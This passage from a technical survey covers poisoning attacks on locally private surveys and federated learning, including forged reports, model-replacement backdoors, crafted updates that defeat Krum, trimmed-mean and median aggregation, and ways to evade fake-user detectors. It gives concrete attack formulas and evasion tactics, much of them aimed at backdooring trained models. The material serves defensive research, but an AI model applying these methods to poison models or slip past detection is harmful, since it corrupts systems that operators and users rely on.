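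Many collectors want only a list of the most popular items. When there are too many possible items to estimate every frequency, a collector can use the prefix extending method, which represents each item as a string of bits and divides the users into groups. The collector uses the first group's reports to identify the most common beginnings of strings, and each later group's reports to extend them by a few more bits. An attacker uses fake users to promote the beginnings of the target items' strings in every group.

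With 5% fake users, the maximal gain attack put ten randomly chosen targets into the top 15 on all three datasets. It could also put 15 targets into the top 20. The random item attack put no targets on the list, even with 10% fake users. The privacy budget had almost no effect on the maximal gain attack's success here.

*Poisoning Attacks to Local Differential Privacy for Ranking Estimation* (2025) covers attacks on rankings in more detail. It defines the cost of an attack and the best items to attack, and estimates the probability that a given attack will succeed. An attacker could use these results to plan a budget.

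### Normalisation and fake-user detection

The experiments on defences also included a third protocol, optimised local hashing (OLH). Each user picks a random hash function, which sorts the items into a few buckets (four when ε is 1). The user's device randomises the bucket that contains the true item and reports the result along with the function. The report supports every item in the reported bucket. A fake user attacks OLH by looking for a function that puts as many targets as possible into one bucket.

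Cao and colleagues tried two main defences. For normalisation, they subtracted the lowest estimate from every estimate and divided the results by their new total. For fake-user detection, they searched for sets of items that appeared together in suspiciously many reports and removed the users who had sent those reports. The table gives the gains of the maximal gain attack on the census data, with ten targets and 5% fake users.

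| Protocol | No defence | Normalisation | Fake-user detection | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| kRR | 2.72 | 0.43 | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| OUE | 1.58 | 0.46 | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |
| OLH | 1.18 | 0.43 | 1.18 | 0.43 |

Normalisation turns the estimates into values that real frequencies could take, but they can still be wrong. A gain of 0.43 still means that the targets' combined share of the population appears 43 percentage points too high. Normalisation also leaves the order of the items unchanged, so it does not protect a list of the most popular ones.

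Detection works so well for OUE because all the forged reports have a 1 at the same ten places. The probability that an honest report has 1s at ten given places is at most about 4 in a million. Among roughly 410,000 reports, the collector should see at most one or two such honest reports, while the attack adds about 20,500. With only two targets, the method fails because between 7% and 13% of honest reports have a 1 at both places. The method also can't detect forged kRR reports, because every kRR report, honest or forged, names a single item.

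The attack on OLH escaped detection by accident, because the researchers let each fake user try only 1,000 hash functions. A random function has a 1 in 256 chance of putting five targets into the same one of four buckets, so with five targets a fake user usually finds one that does. With ten targets the chance is about 1 in 262,000, so each fake user has to use a function that covers only some of them. Different fake users then support different subsets, and the full set of ten no longer stands out.

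The researchers then did the same thing on purpose against OUE, having each fake user support a random selection of the targets. This reduced the gain but evaded the detector. Proof-of-work puzzles would increase the computing time needed for each fake account, but honest users would have to solve them too, often on phones.

### Better detectors and better disguises

Detection has since improved. In *Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks to Local Differential Privacy*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) noticed that the forgers' disguise could reveal their presence. Every forged OUE report contains exactly the average number of 1s, but honest reports vary. With 1,024 items and ε = 1, only about 3% of honest reports contain exactly that number. If 5% of users are forgers, the share among all reports rises to nearly 8%.

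Their detector looks for such excesses and then for items that the suspected users have in common. Its F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is lowered by both missed fake users and genuine users wrongly flagged, was about 0.8 in most cases against the maximal gain attack. The earlier detector scored about 0.3. The new detector also caught the version of the attack in which each fake user supports only some of the targets.

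Li and colleagues then designed an attack to defeat their own detector. The fake users vary the number of 1s in their reports to match the distribution in honest users' reports. The detector's F1 score fell to 0 on all three datasets when fake users made up 1% to 10% of all users.

The researchers had more success with a test that detects only whether an attack has taken place. True counts can't add up to more than the number of users, but promoting several items at once can push the estimated counts past that limit. The test adds up the counts that are too high to be noise and raises an alarm if the total is too large. In trials where half the surveys were under attack, it was right almost every time when at least 5% of users were fake. With 1% fake users, it did no better than chance on a dataset of emoji use, though it was 98% accurate for OUE on the synthetic data. A collector who gets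 an alarm still doesn't know which reports to remove, and must either repeat the survey or try to correct the result.

Several methods attempt the correction. *LDPRecover* (2024) treats the observed frequencies as a mixture of genuine and fake ones and tries to recover the genuine part without knowing the details of the attack. *LDPGuard*, by Huang, Ouyang and colleagues (2024), first estimates the percentage of fake users and then applies a defence designed for the particular attack. It needs two rounds of reports, which Li and colleagues say may be impractical. When Li and colleagues compared correction methods, leaving out LDPGuard, they found that requiring frequencies to be non-negative and sum to 1 mattered most. LDPRecover reduced the attacker's gain less than they had expected.

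For numerical data such as ages and incomes, the collector can check the reports against a simulation. In *On the Robustness of LDP Protocols for Numerical Attributes*, Li, Li and colleagues (2024) generate artificial users from the estimated distribution, run them through the real randomiser, and compare the output with the reports received. Forged reports usually lack the randomness of genuine ones. With 5% of users under the attacker's control, the detector's AUC stayed above 0.92 for the most vulnerable protocols. (AUC measures how well a detector separates two groups, from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect separation.) Attacks that evaded the detector had little more effect than lying about the input to the randomiser.

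If a protocol collects several reports from each user, comparing them can also help detect fake users. Wu and colleagues found that fake users in PrivKVM sent highly correlated data from round to round, while honest users' reports varied because of the noise. This comparison almost eliminated the attacker's gain when there were few fake users and few targets, but not when there were many of either.

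### Forged links in a social network

In surveys that ask users about their connections to each other, a single forged bit can affect thousands of calculations. In *Data Poisoning Attacks to Locally Differentially Private Triangle Counting Protocols*, Han, Tong and colleagues (2026) studied surveys that estimate the number of triangles (groups of three people who all know each other) in a network. Analysts use this count to study how closely knit a network is. Each user's device randomises a list of bits, one for each other person in the network, each recording whether the user knows that person.

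In one such protocol, TCountRR, the collector converts each reported bit X into Y = (X(e^ε + 1) − 1)/(e^ε − 1). It then multiplies the three Y values in each group of three people and adds up the products. With ε = 1, a reported link becomes 1.58 and a missing one becomes −0.58. In a network of 10,000 people, each pair belongs to 9,998 groups of three, so one forged link changes 9,998 products.

Han and colleagues limit how many bits each compromised user may change, and again separate tampering before randomisation from tampering after it. Their strongest attack changes the links in the randomised list that should raise the final count most. It needs some knowledge of the network, but a version that used only partial knowledge, such as the compromised users' own connections, also distorted the counts on four real networks. They tried two simple defences, but neither removing users with an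 abnormal number of links nor searching for patterns that recur across reports was sufficient.

Companies may also survey a network repeatedly as it changes. *Poisoning Attacks to Local Differential Privacy Protocols for Dynamic Graphs* (2026) considers an attacker who controls a different set of fake accounts in each period, so suspending the accounts caught in one period doesn't end the attack.

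### Attacks that no detector can recognise

All these detectors depend on the attacker sending reports that honest users wouldn't. *Manipulation Attacks in Local Differential Privacy* (Cheu, Smith and Ullman, 2019) proved that an attacker can avoid sending such reports and still do more damage than a user who only lies about their data. This attacker has no target item and just wants the overall result to be wrong.

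In a yes-or-no survey with ε = 0.1, for example, honest devices report the true answer with probability 0.525. If every user's true answer is "yes", about 52.5% of the reports will be "yes". If the population is instead evenly split and 5% of the users are fake and always report "yes", the expected share of "yes" reports is 0.95 × 0.5 + 0.05, which is also 52.5%. The collector can't reliably tell these two cases apart from the reports alone. Only outside knowledge, such as the results of an earlier survey, could help.

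Cheu and colleagues extended this to every protocol in which each user sends a single report and the collector never replies. If an attacker controls m of the n users, lying can shift an average by about m/n, while forging can shift it by about m/(εn), whatever formula the collector uses to combine the reports. When the collector wants the frequencies of d items, the total error across them can reach about √d/ε times m/n, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The survey therefore becomes worthless once the share of fake users reaches roughly ε/√d, which is about 3% for 1,024 items and ε = 1.

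This result is consistent with the success of the later detectors, which catch attacks that produce impossible totals or oddly uniform reports. An attacker who promotes a few items as strongly as possible tends to leave such evidence, but one who imitates the reports of some other plausible population does not.

Collectors can still limit the damage by choosing a more resistant protocol. For frequency estimation, the simplest extension of the yes-or-no survey has each user send one bit per item, as OUE does. Cheu and colleagues calculate that fake users can then cause errors of about md/(εn), which is √d times larger than necessary, or 32 times with 1,024 items. The most resistant protocols generally use shared public randomness to shrink each report to a single bit, so that a fake user has less to falsify. These protocols are just as accurate when every user is honest.

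In 2024 experiments, Li and colleagues also found that protocols based on hashing resisted attacks better when the server assigned the hash functions than when users chose their own. Fake users could no longer search for a function that helped the attack. Cao and colleagues had rejected this defence because a dishonest server might pick functions that expose users' items. That objection seems mistaken for OLH, because the user's device still randomises the bucket it reports. No bucket is more than e^ε times as likely for one item as for another, whatever function the server picks.

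A more thorough remedy is to add the noise after combining the answers, using cryptography to hide each answer from the collector. Fake users then have no randomised message to forge and can only lie about their answers. Cao and colleagues point out that this also removes the tradeoff between privacy and security, because a liar's gain doesn't depend on ε. However, this approach requires much more computation.

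The bounds also apply when users send gradients instead of survey answers. If each participant in training randomises their gradient for privacy and the server averages the results, forged messages can shift the average by about m/(εn), which is again 1/ε times as far as false data can shift it.

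## Crafted updates in federated learning

When the server averages the updates it receives, a single client can choose the global model. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved this in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* for every aggregation rule that adds up the updates with fixed non-zero weights. Suppose the attacker wants the average of m updates to be U, and the other clients' updates add up to S. The attacker sends mU − S, and the average becomes (S + mU − S)/m = U. In the earlier example with ten clients, the attacker sent 10 × (−8) − 9 × 2.18 = −99.62.

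Hitting U exactly requires knowing S, but an attacker who only wants to ruin the model can send any very large vector.

### Model replacement and boosted updates

Two papers from 2018 exploited the weakness of averaging more selectively, changing chosen outputs while leaving the model's general accuracy intact. Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, call their method model replacement. The attacker trains a model X that does the normal task well and contains a backdoor. If the current global model is w, the attacker sends w + m(X − w), and the server cancels the multiplication when it divides by m to average the updates. The new global model is X plus the honest clients' combined changes divided by m. Late in training those changes are small and partly cancel, so the new model is very close to X.

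"How To Backdoor Federated Learning" reports experiments in which one client acting in one round brought the model to 100% accuracy on the backdoor task. The triggers could be ordinary features of a scene, so the attacker would not have to alter the image. For example, a poisoned image classifier might label every car with a racing stripe as a bird.

*Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens* (Bhagoji, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2018) tested an attack in which one malicious client out of ten tried to get a particular sandal classified as a sneaker. The client computed the update that would achieve this and multiplied it by ten to offset the server's averaging. Within a few rounds, the global model classified the sandal as a sneaker with high confidence and still performed well on other images. Because a boosted update looks unusual, the paper also tested a version that alternated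 between pursuing the target and making the update resemble an honest one. This version passed two checks the server might run, one on accuracy and one on distance from the other updates.

Each group criticized the other's method. Bhagoji and colleagues reported that model replacement is ineffective until the global model is close to convergence. Bagdasaryan and colleagues replied that boosting requires the attacker to take part in every round and does not work on large networks. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) calls model replacement highly effective but less realistic.

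### Krum, trimmed mean and median

Robust aggregation rules limit how far one value can move the result, either by discarding values far from the rest or by giving them no extra weight for their distance.

Blanchard and colleagues showed that two colluding clients can defeat a server that chooses the update with the smallest total squared distance to all the others. Suppose five honest clients send 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 and 1.4 for a single parameter. One attacker sends 100, and the other sends 17.67, which is the average of all seven values. The server chooses 17.67 because the average of a set of points has the smallest total squared distance to them.

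Their rule, Krum, avoids this by leaving distant updates out of the comparison. The server scores each update by summing the squared distances to its m − c − 2 nearest neighbours, where m is the number of clients and c is the maximum number that are compromised. The update with the lowest score becomes the new global model. In the example, m is 7 and c is 2, so each value has three neighbours. The value 17.67 scores about 804, while 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3 tie for the lowest score at 0.06, so the server selects an honest value. Krum's guarantee requires m to be greater than 2c + 2.

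Two other rules treat each parameter separately. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, analysed both:

- For the trimmed mean, the server sorts the clients' values for a parameter, removes the β largest and the β smallest, and averages the rest. β should be at least c.
- For the median, the server takes the middle value for each parameter, or the average of the middle two.

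Multi-Krum averages several low-scoring updates instead of adopting one. Bulyan uses Krum repeatedly to select a group of updates, then applies a kind of trimmed mean to the group. The second step helps because an update can be fairly close to the others overall and still have one wildly wrong parameter.

The proofs for all these rules depend on demanding conditions. Yin and colleagues assumed that every client's examples come from the same distribution. If each of m clients has n examples and a fraction α of the clients are compromised, the trimmed mean's error is of order α/√n + 1/√(nm). No method can achieve a better order when the loss is strongly convex, meaning roughly that it is shaped like a bowl with one lowest point. A neural network's loss does not have this shape. The formula also leaves out constants, so an error of 100/√n counts as the same order as 1/√n, as Fang and colleagues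 point out.

*Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) notes that the worst-case error of the trimmed mean and the median grows with the square root of the number of parameters without the extra assumptions Yin and colleagues made about the shape of the gradient distribution. For a model with a million parameters, that is 1,000 times the best achievable rate.

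Krum's proof holds only if honest clients estimate the gradient accurately. With 100 clients, 20 of them compromised, the formula in Blanchard and colleagues' paper implies that the true gradient must be at least 36 times as long as the typical error in one client's estimate. Larger batches reduce this error, but the gradient shrinks towards zero as training approaches a minimum, so the condition is likely to fail eventually.

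The proofs also concern whether training converges, which a targeted attack doesn't need to prevent. In Bhagoji and colleagues' experiments, Krum selected the malicious client's update in 26 of 40 rounds, and the attack achieved its target. Against median aggregation, the attacker didn't need to boost the update. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that Krum made their backdoor attack more effective.

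### Pushing each parameter backwards

Fang and colleagues wanted to know how much an untargeted attacker could do against these rules. In each round, let w be the global model that the server would compute if every client were honest, and w′ the one it computes under attack. For each parameter j, let sⱼ be +1 if honest training would have raised the parameter and −1 if it would have lowered it. The attacker chooses the crafted updates to maximise

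s₁(w₁ − w′₁) + s₂(w₂ − w′₂) + … + s_d(w_d − w′_d),

where d is the number of parameters. In other words, the attacker pushes every parameter as far as possible against the direction in which it would have moved. A small push can do serious damage because the attacker repeats it in every round.

Direction was essential to the attack on the trimmed mean. When the attack pushed each parameter as far as it could in either direction, the final model's error rate was 0.10, slightly lower than with no attack. When it always pushed backwards, the error rate was 0.52.

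A compromised client can shift a trimmed mean even though the server discards the extreme values. Suppose a parameter stands at 1.0 and five honest clients would send 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 and 1.4. The server removes the highest and lowest values and averages the other three, so the parameter rises to 1.2. Now suppose the fifth client is compromised and sends 0.9 instead of 1.4. The server removes 0.9 and 1.3 and averages 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, so the parameter rises only to 1.1, which is half the original step.

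The server discarded the 0.9 as the lowest value instead of the honest 1.0, which stayed in the average. It also discarded an honest 1.3 as the highest value. Sending −1,000 would have had the same effect, so the attacker gains nothing from an extreme value. Fang and colleagues chose values just outside the honest range to avoid standing out. They used the same attack on the median, which in this example also falls from 1.2 to 1.1.

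The damage in one round depends on how much the honest clients disagree. Suppose 20 of 100 clients are compromised and the honest values follow a normal distribution. The attack then moves the median by about 0.3 standard deviations, and the trimmed mean by about 0.4 if the server trims 20 values from each end. When the honest step is smaller than this shift, the parameter moves the wrong way. *Fall of Empires* (2019), which describes attacks on the median and Krum developed at about the same time, gives an example with three honest gradients of −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, whose average is 0.1. Two attackers send −4 and −2, which makes the median of all five −0.1.

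To carry out the attack perfectly, the attacker must know what the honest clients will send. Fang and colleagues also tested an attacker who sees only the data and local models on the compromised clients. This attacker first computes the updates those clients would have sent honestly, then uses their average to guess the direction in which each parameter will change and their spread to guess the range of honest values. In one test against the trimmed mean with 100 clients, the attacker guessed the direction correctly for 76% of the parameters.

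### Crafted updates that support one another

Krum selects one client's update and discards the rest, so the attacker has to get it to select a crafted update. Fang and colleagues start from the server's latest global model and shift every parameter by the same amount, λ, in the direction opposite to the one it would move without the attack. They look for a large λ at which Krum still selects the result. Krum selects the update with the lowest score, so the other compromised clients send almost identical updates to lower the crafted update's score.

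With 100 clients and 20 of them compromised, Krum scores each update by adding up the distances to its 78 nearest neighbours. For a crafted update, 19 of those neighbours are other crafted updates almost identical to it, so nearly all of its score comes from the remaining 59, which are honest. An honest update has no such group of near-identical neighbours.

A simplified calculation shows how much room Krum leaves an attacker. Suppose every honest update lies at a distance R from the honest average, in its own random direction. In a model with many parameters, two random directions are almost perpendicular, so any two honest updates are about 1.41R apart. A lone crafted update at a distance D from the average scores lower than the honest ones only if D is less than R. With 19 accomplices, it can have the lowest score at distances up to about 1.28R, so Krum can choose a crafted update that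 is further from the honest average than any honest one. Over many rounds, the honest errors largely cancel because they point in random directions, while the crafted errors all work against learning.

The attack in *Fall of Empires* works at an even smaller distance from the honest updates. Every attacker sends the average of the honest gradients multiplied by a small negative number. This vector is close to zero, and noisy honest gradients can be closer to it than to each other. If Krum selects it, the model takes a small step backwards.

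### Error rates under attack

Fang and colleagues tested their attacks on four datasets: handwritten digits (MNIST), pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST), tissue images from patients with colorectal cancer (CH-MNIST), and diagnostic records for breast cancer. By default, 20 of the 100 clients were compromised, and some clients had many more examples of one class than of others. The server knew exactly how many clients were compromised, which gave it an advantage. For comparison, they also tested random updates and a data poisoning attack in which the compromised clients flipped all their labels and then trained honestly.

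The table gives error rates for logistic regression, a simple classifier, on MNIST. Guessing among ten digits would give 0.90.

| Aggregation rule | No attack | Flipped labels | Crafted updates, partial knowledge | Crafted updates, full knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.52 |
| Median | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.29 |

Flipping the labels on a fifth of the clients had almost no effect, but the same clients could make a model trained with Krum nearly useless by crafting their updates, even without seeing anyone else's data. Random updates had no effect here either, so the attack depended on choosing the values carefully. Krum was usually the weakest of the three rules, probably because it uses only one client's update in each round. With a neural network on Fashion-MNIST, the partial-knowledge attack raised its error from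 0.16 to 0.90, which is no better than guessing.

Label flipping was sometimes more harmful. On the tissue images, it raised the error under the trimmed mean from 0.17 to 0.37, while crafted updates raised it to 0.69. On the breast cancer records, flipped labels raised Krum's error from 0.03 to 0.14, and crafted updates raised it to 0.17. Crafted updates therefore do more damage than flipped labels, but how much more depends heavily on the task.

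Several changes to the set-up reduced the damage but did not prevent it. The attacks became effective once the attacker controlled more than about 10% to 15% of the clients. They were weaker when clients did more training between messages, because the honest models were then more alike. Keeping the best global model from any round, instead of the last, reduced the error for a neural network under Krum only from 0.75 to 0.69. The server could not rely on a sudden rise in training error to detect the attack, because the error kept falling until training converged.

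An attacker who doesn't know the aggregation rule can guess one and design updates for it, and the attack may still work if the guess is wrong. Updates designed for Krum raised the error from 0.12 to 0.15 under the trimmed mean and from 0.14 to 0.36 under Bulyan, which is built on Krum. But updates designed for the trimmed mean had no effect on Krum.

### Ten days of computing for 240 examples

Flipping labels is a crude way to poison data, so Fang and colleagues also tried back-gradient optimisation, which was then the leading untargeted data poisoning attack on classifiers with more than two classes. It searches for the training examples that will do the most harm to a model. The search is so slow that they had to use a sample of only 6,000 MNIST images. Producing 240 poisoned examples, equal to 4% of the sample, took ten days on one graphics processor.

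In central training, the poisoned examples raised the error of logistic regression from 0.10 to 0.16. For federated training, the researchers divided the 6,000 images among 100 clients, 20 of them compromised. The table shows the results when they spread the poisoned examples evenly among those 20, which had a larger effect than giving them all to one client.

| Aggregation rule | No attack | Optimised poisoned data | Crafted updates, partial knowledge |
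|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.54 |
| Krum | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.85 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.27 |
| Median | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.19 |

Under the plain mean, the poisoned data did almost as much harm as in central training. The robust rules removed most of that harm but were much less successful against crafted updates.

This is good evidence that crafting updates was the better attack in 2019, but the two attackers did not have equal resources. Each compromised client received about 12 poisoned examples and kept about 60 clean ones from the original sample, although an attacker who controls a client could replace all its data. The poisoned examples were also optimised for central training and stayed the same throughout, while the crafted updates were tailored to the server's rule and changed every round. Later theoretical work considers what a data poisoner could do without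 these limits.

The two papers on targeted attacks also found that data poisoning was weaker than crafted updates when the server averaged clients' updates. Bhagoji and colleagues gave their malicious client up to 1,000 copies of the sandal labelled as a sneaker, and the global model still classified it correctly. In a central dataset, about 50 poisoned examples can be enough for this kind of attack. Averaging diluted the malicious client's influence, and multiplying its whole update to compensate damaged the model's general performance. In Bagdasaryan and colleagues' word-prediction task with 80,000 participants, a backdoor that worked half the time required 8 compromised participants with model replacement and 400 with data poisoning.

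### Rejecting updates by error or by loss

If the server has some trusted examples, it can use them to test how each update affects the model. Fang and colleagues built two defences on this idea, one adapted from Reject on Negative Impact and the other from TRIM, a method for cleaning datasets that searches for the model and subset of training examples that together give the lowest loss.

In both defences, the server computes the global model twice for each update, once with the update and once without it. It compares the two models on a small validation set, which had 100 examples in the experiments. Error-based rejection measures how much the update increases the number of mistakes, and loss-based rejection measures how much it increases the loss. The server removes the c updates with the largest increases and applies its usual aggregation rule to the rest. It can also combine the two tests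 by removing every update that either one rejects.

The next table shows the error rates for logistic regression on MNIST with a partial-knowledge attacker. Without an attack, the error rates were between 0.12 and 0.14.

| Server's rule | Rule the attack was designed for | No rejection | By error | By loss | By either |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | Krum | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Trimmed mean | Trimmed mean | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
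| Median | Trimmed mean | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| Median | Krum | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 |

Loss-based rejection completely undid the attack on the trimmed mean. It did better than error-based rejection, probably because one update in 100 rarely changes the number of mistakes on 100 examples, while the loss reflects even slight changes.

Neither test protected Krum, probably because the attacker submits several almost identical crafted updates. If the server leaves one out, Krum can choose another, so the two global models hardly differ and the crafted update appears harmless. In other cases, such as the last row of the table, rejection made matters worse because the server threw out honest updates. Fang and colleagues add that these defences make the model slower to learn from new data, since an honest client with unfamiliar examples can look like an attacker.

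Both tests also require the server to examine each update separately, as do Krum and the median, but secure aggregation prevents this. Bagdasaryan and colleagues argue that secure aggregation therefore protects attackers along with everyone else.

### Stronger attacks and a spectral defence

In *Manipulating the Byzantine*, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2021) showed that Fang and colleagues had underestimated the danger in some settings and overestimated their own attack in others. When every client's data came from the same distribution, Fang and colleagues' attack lowered accuracy on MNIST under the trimmed mean by only 1.8 percentage points, while a better attack lowered it by 11.0. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the two attacks lowered accuracy by 15.8 and 45.8 points respectively, from a starting accuracy of 67.7%. In both cases, 20% of the clients were malicious and the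 attacker knew the honest updates.

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's attack starts with the average of the honest updates the attacker knows and adds a harmful direction multiplied by a number, γ. In an earlier attack on Krum, Fang and colleagues started with a large multiplier, halved it until Krum accepted the crafted update, then stopped. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr continue the search to find the largest multiplier that works. They also choose the direction for each task by testing the attack on a small simulated federation. Against Krum on MNIST, one direction lowered accuracy by 24.1 points, while another raised it by 4.7.

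They also designed attacks that require no knowledge of the server's aggregation rule. The Min-Max attack keeps the crafted update's distance from every honest update within the largest distance between any two honest updates. A rule that discards outliers by distance then has trouble rejecting the crafted update without rejecting honest clients too. On CIFAR-10, the attack lowered accuracy under the trimmed mean by 38.7 points even when the attacker couldn't see the honest updates.

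Attacks were weaker when the server sampled only some clients in each round. With 10 of 50 clients taking part at a time, the full-knowledge attack on the trimmed mean lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy by 14.0 points instead of 45.8, because many rounds included few malicious clients or none.

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr also consider Fang and colleagues' rejection defences fundamentally broken. If the malicious updates are enormous, the trimmed mean discards them whether or not the update being tested is included. Every update then appears about equally harmless, and the server keeps some malicious ones. In their experiments, this attack reduced accuracy on MNIST from 96.1% to 11.9%, far worse than under the trimmed mean alone. However, the result seems to depend on the server taking a plain average of the updates it keeps. Fang and colleagues describe applying the robust rule again at that point,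 which should still remove enormous values even when the tests fail to identify the malicious updates.

Their own defence, divide-and-conquer (DnC), looks for a direction that the malicious updates share. To move the global model far, the crafted updates must differ from the honest ones consistently in some direction. The server finds the direction in which the updates vary most, measures how far each update lies from the average in that direction, and removes the most extreme. Using every parameter would take too much computing, so the server works with a random sample of 10,000. An attacker can evade the filter by keeping the crafted updates close to the honest average, but those updates do little damage.

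On CIFAR-10, the worst attack on the best earlier rule reduced accuracy by 36.8 points. The worst attack on DnC reduced it by only 6.1 points, even though that attack was designed specifically to defeat DnC. The defence was much less reliable on FEMNIST, a handwriting dataset in which each client has one person's letters and digits. Honest updates there already differ in many directions, so the malicious ones don't stand out. An attacker who knew the honest updates could reduce accuracy from 86.6% to 7.3%, but one who didn't could reduce it only to 73.9%, which is the more relevant figure for most real systems.

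### A limit on every aggregation rule

The trouble with FEMNIST is partly unavoidable. If 80 clients send 0 and 20 send 1, the 20 may be attackers, which makes the honest average 0. Or the 20 may be honest clients with unusual data and 20 of the other 80 may be attackers, which makes it 0.25. The server receives the same messages in both cases, so no formula can return the honest average in both.

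Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues measure this with a robustness coefficient in *Byzantine Machine Learning* (2026). The coefficient is the largest value of the squared distance between the rule's result and the honest average, divided by the honest updates' average squared distance from that average. A coefficient of zero would mean attackers have no influence. For any rule, the coefficient is at least c/(m − 2c), which is 1/3 with 100 clients and 20 attackers. The example above reaches this value if the server outputs 0, because the squared error is 0.0625 and the honest variance is 0.1875.

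The common rules are further from perfect. For the same numbers of clients and attackers, the paper's formulas put Krum's coefficient between 1.58 and 7.8. The upper limit is slightly better than the 8 given by *Fixing by Mixing* (2023). Engineers had long preferred Multi-Krum because it performed better in tests, but this paper was the first to prove it robust. When Multi-Krum averages 80 updates, its coefficient is between 1.33 and 4.4.

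Since the coefficient is a ratio, the absolute error that attackers can cause grows with the differences between honest clients. Fang et al., and later Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, found that attacks generally did more damage as clients' data became less alike. A server could reduce the danger by accepting only clients with similar data, but learning from clients whose data differ is one of the main reasons to use federated learning.

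## Fake clients and the dispute over deployed federated systems

In most experiments on robust aggregation, the attacker controlled about a fifth of the clients. Google's Gboard keyboard has roughly a billion installations, so a fifth of its clients would be about 200 million phones. In *Back to the Drawing Board*, Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) argued that no attacker could control that many and that deployed federated systems are much safer than earlier research had suggested. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr had designed some of the strongest attacks on robust aggregation, and their two co-authors worked at Google.

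### The sceptics' attacker

Shejwalkar and colleagues distinguish two kinds of federated learning. In cross-device learning, the clients are thousands to billions of phones or similar devices, and the server picks a small random sample of them in each round. In cross-silo learning, the clients are at most about a hundred organisations, such as banks or hospitals, and all of them take part in every round.

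For cross-device learning, the paper caps the share of clients an attacker can use at 0.01% if the attacker sends crafted updates, and at 0.1% if the attacker only feeds false examples to an unmodified app. These limits are informed estimates based on surveys of deployed systems and discussions among specialists, not measurements.

The lower limit reflects the difficulty of breaking into phones. An attacker could buy phones for about $25 each and disable their protections, or rent a network of hijacked phones that security companies haven't noticed. The attacker would then have to avoid Android's checks and pay engineers to keep the malicious code working as the app changed. At that price, 0.01% of Gboard's clients would cost $2.5 million and 20% would cost $5 billion. Anyone with that much access could make money more directly by stealing passwords or committing advertising fraud. An insider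 at the company that makes the app might reach a large share of phones, but would probably control the server as well.

Data poisoning is easier than forging an update because the attacker only has to influence a client's data, without breaking into its software. It is also weaker, because the update must be one that the software could compute from some set of examples. Shejwalkar and colleagues illustrate this with the function max(x, y), whose gradient with respect to either input is always 0 or 1, whatever the data. A client that forges its gradient can send any number, such as 1,000.

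They tested both attackers on three datasets. FEMNIST, a handwriting dataset, had 34,000 clients, and the server sampled 50 per round. CIFAR-10, a set of photographs, had 1,000 clients, and Purchase, a set of shopping records that the model sorts into 100 types of customer, had 5,000. For CIFAR-10 and Purchase, the server sampled 25 clients per round. The table gives the accuracy they reported when the server simply averaged the updates.

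| Dataset | No attack | Poisoned data, 0.1% of clients | Crafted updates, 0.01% of clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

The paper gives inconsistent figures for FEMNIST. Its detailed results put the loss at about 5 points for poisoned data and 2 for crafted updates, while its table lists 2 and 10. By either set of figures, the model still learned, although earlier papers had claimed that a single malicious client could prevent this.

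Robust aggregation reduced the losses to 1 point or less at these shares, and usually to under 1 point even when 1% of clients were malicious. One of the rules was norm-bounding, in which the server shortens any update longer than a set limit and then averages all the updates. It takes about as much computation as plain averaging, whereas the computation Krum needs grows with the square of the number of clients. Shejwalkar and colleagues concluded that deployed systems have little need for the more elaborate rules.

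They also recommend capping the number of examples each client may use. This is a good defense against data poisoning because the app enforces the cap, and an attacker who hasn't altered the app can't remove it. On FEMNIST and CIFAR-10, poisoned data did negligible harm when up to 1% of clients were malicious, even when each malicious client held 1,000 times the average amount of data.

In the cross-silo tests, poisoned data had no effect even with plain averaging. The researchers did not test crafted updates in this setting, because an attacker would have to break into a bank and stay inside throughout training, or persuade the bank to breach its contract. Later researchers who disagree with them about phones accept that verified institutions are harder to attack.

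### How sampling protects a plain average

Plain averaging can fail even when very few clients are malicious. If 0.01% are malicious and each round samples 50 clients, a round has a 0.5% chance of including at least one attacker (1 − 0.9999⁵⁰), so the first attacker appears after about 200 rounds on average. That client then sends an enormous update, which ruins the model and stops it from learning any more.

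Shejwalkar and colleagues scored each run by the best accuracy the model reached in any round, so their figures largely reflect what it had learned before the attack began. A company could go back to its best model only if it saved and tested earlier versions instead of deploying whichever came last.

Sampling also protects much less when the samples are large. According to the same paper, deployed systems may use up to 5,000 clients per round. At that size, 39% of rounds would include an attacker even at the 0.01% limit, and the first attacker would typically appear by the third round. The researchers found that larger samples made crafted updates more damaging to a plain average, and they report that plain averaging was the only rule applications used in practice. Their case for safety therefore depends on companies adopting norm-bounding or something similar.

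The paper argues elsewhere that a fall in accuracy from 85% to around 80% would matter commercially, and that the company might never notice because it has no better model for comparison. By that standard, a loss of 10 points on FEMNIST is serious.

The argument also covers only untargeted attacks, not backdoors. In Bagdasaryan and colleagues' word-prediction task, 8 compromised participants out of 80,000 (0.01%) were enough to plant a backdoor that worked half the time.

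### Clients with no phone behind them

Shejwalkar and colleagues assumed that companies keep fake accounts out. They wrote that if an attacker could run millions of fake accounts, the company should fix that before deploying federated learning. In *MPAF*, Cao and Gong (2022) considered this assumption the weak point. An attacker can use emulators to imitate many Android phones on one computer and has complete control over them, with no owner or antivirus software to evade.

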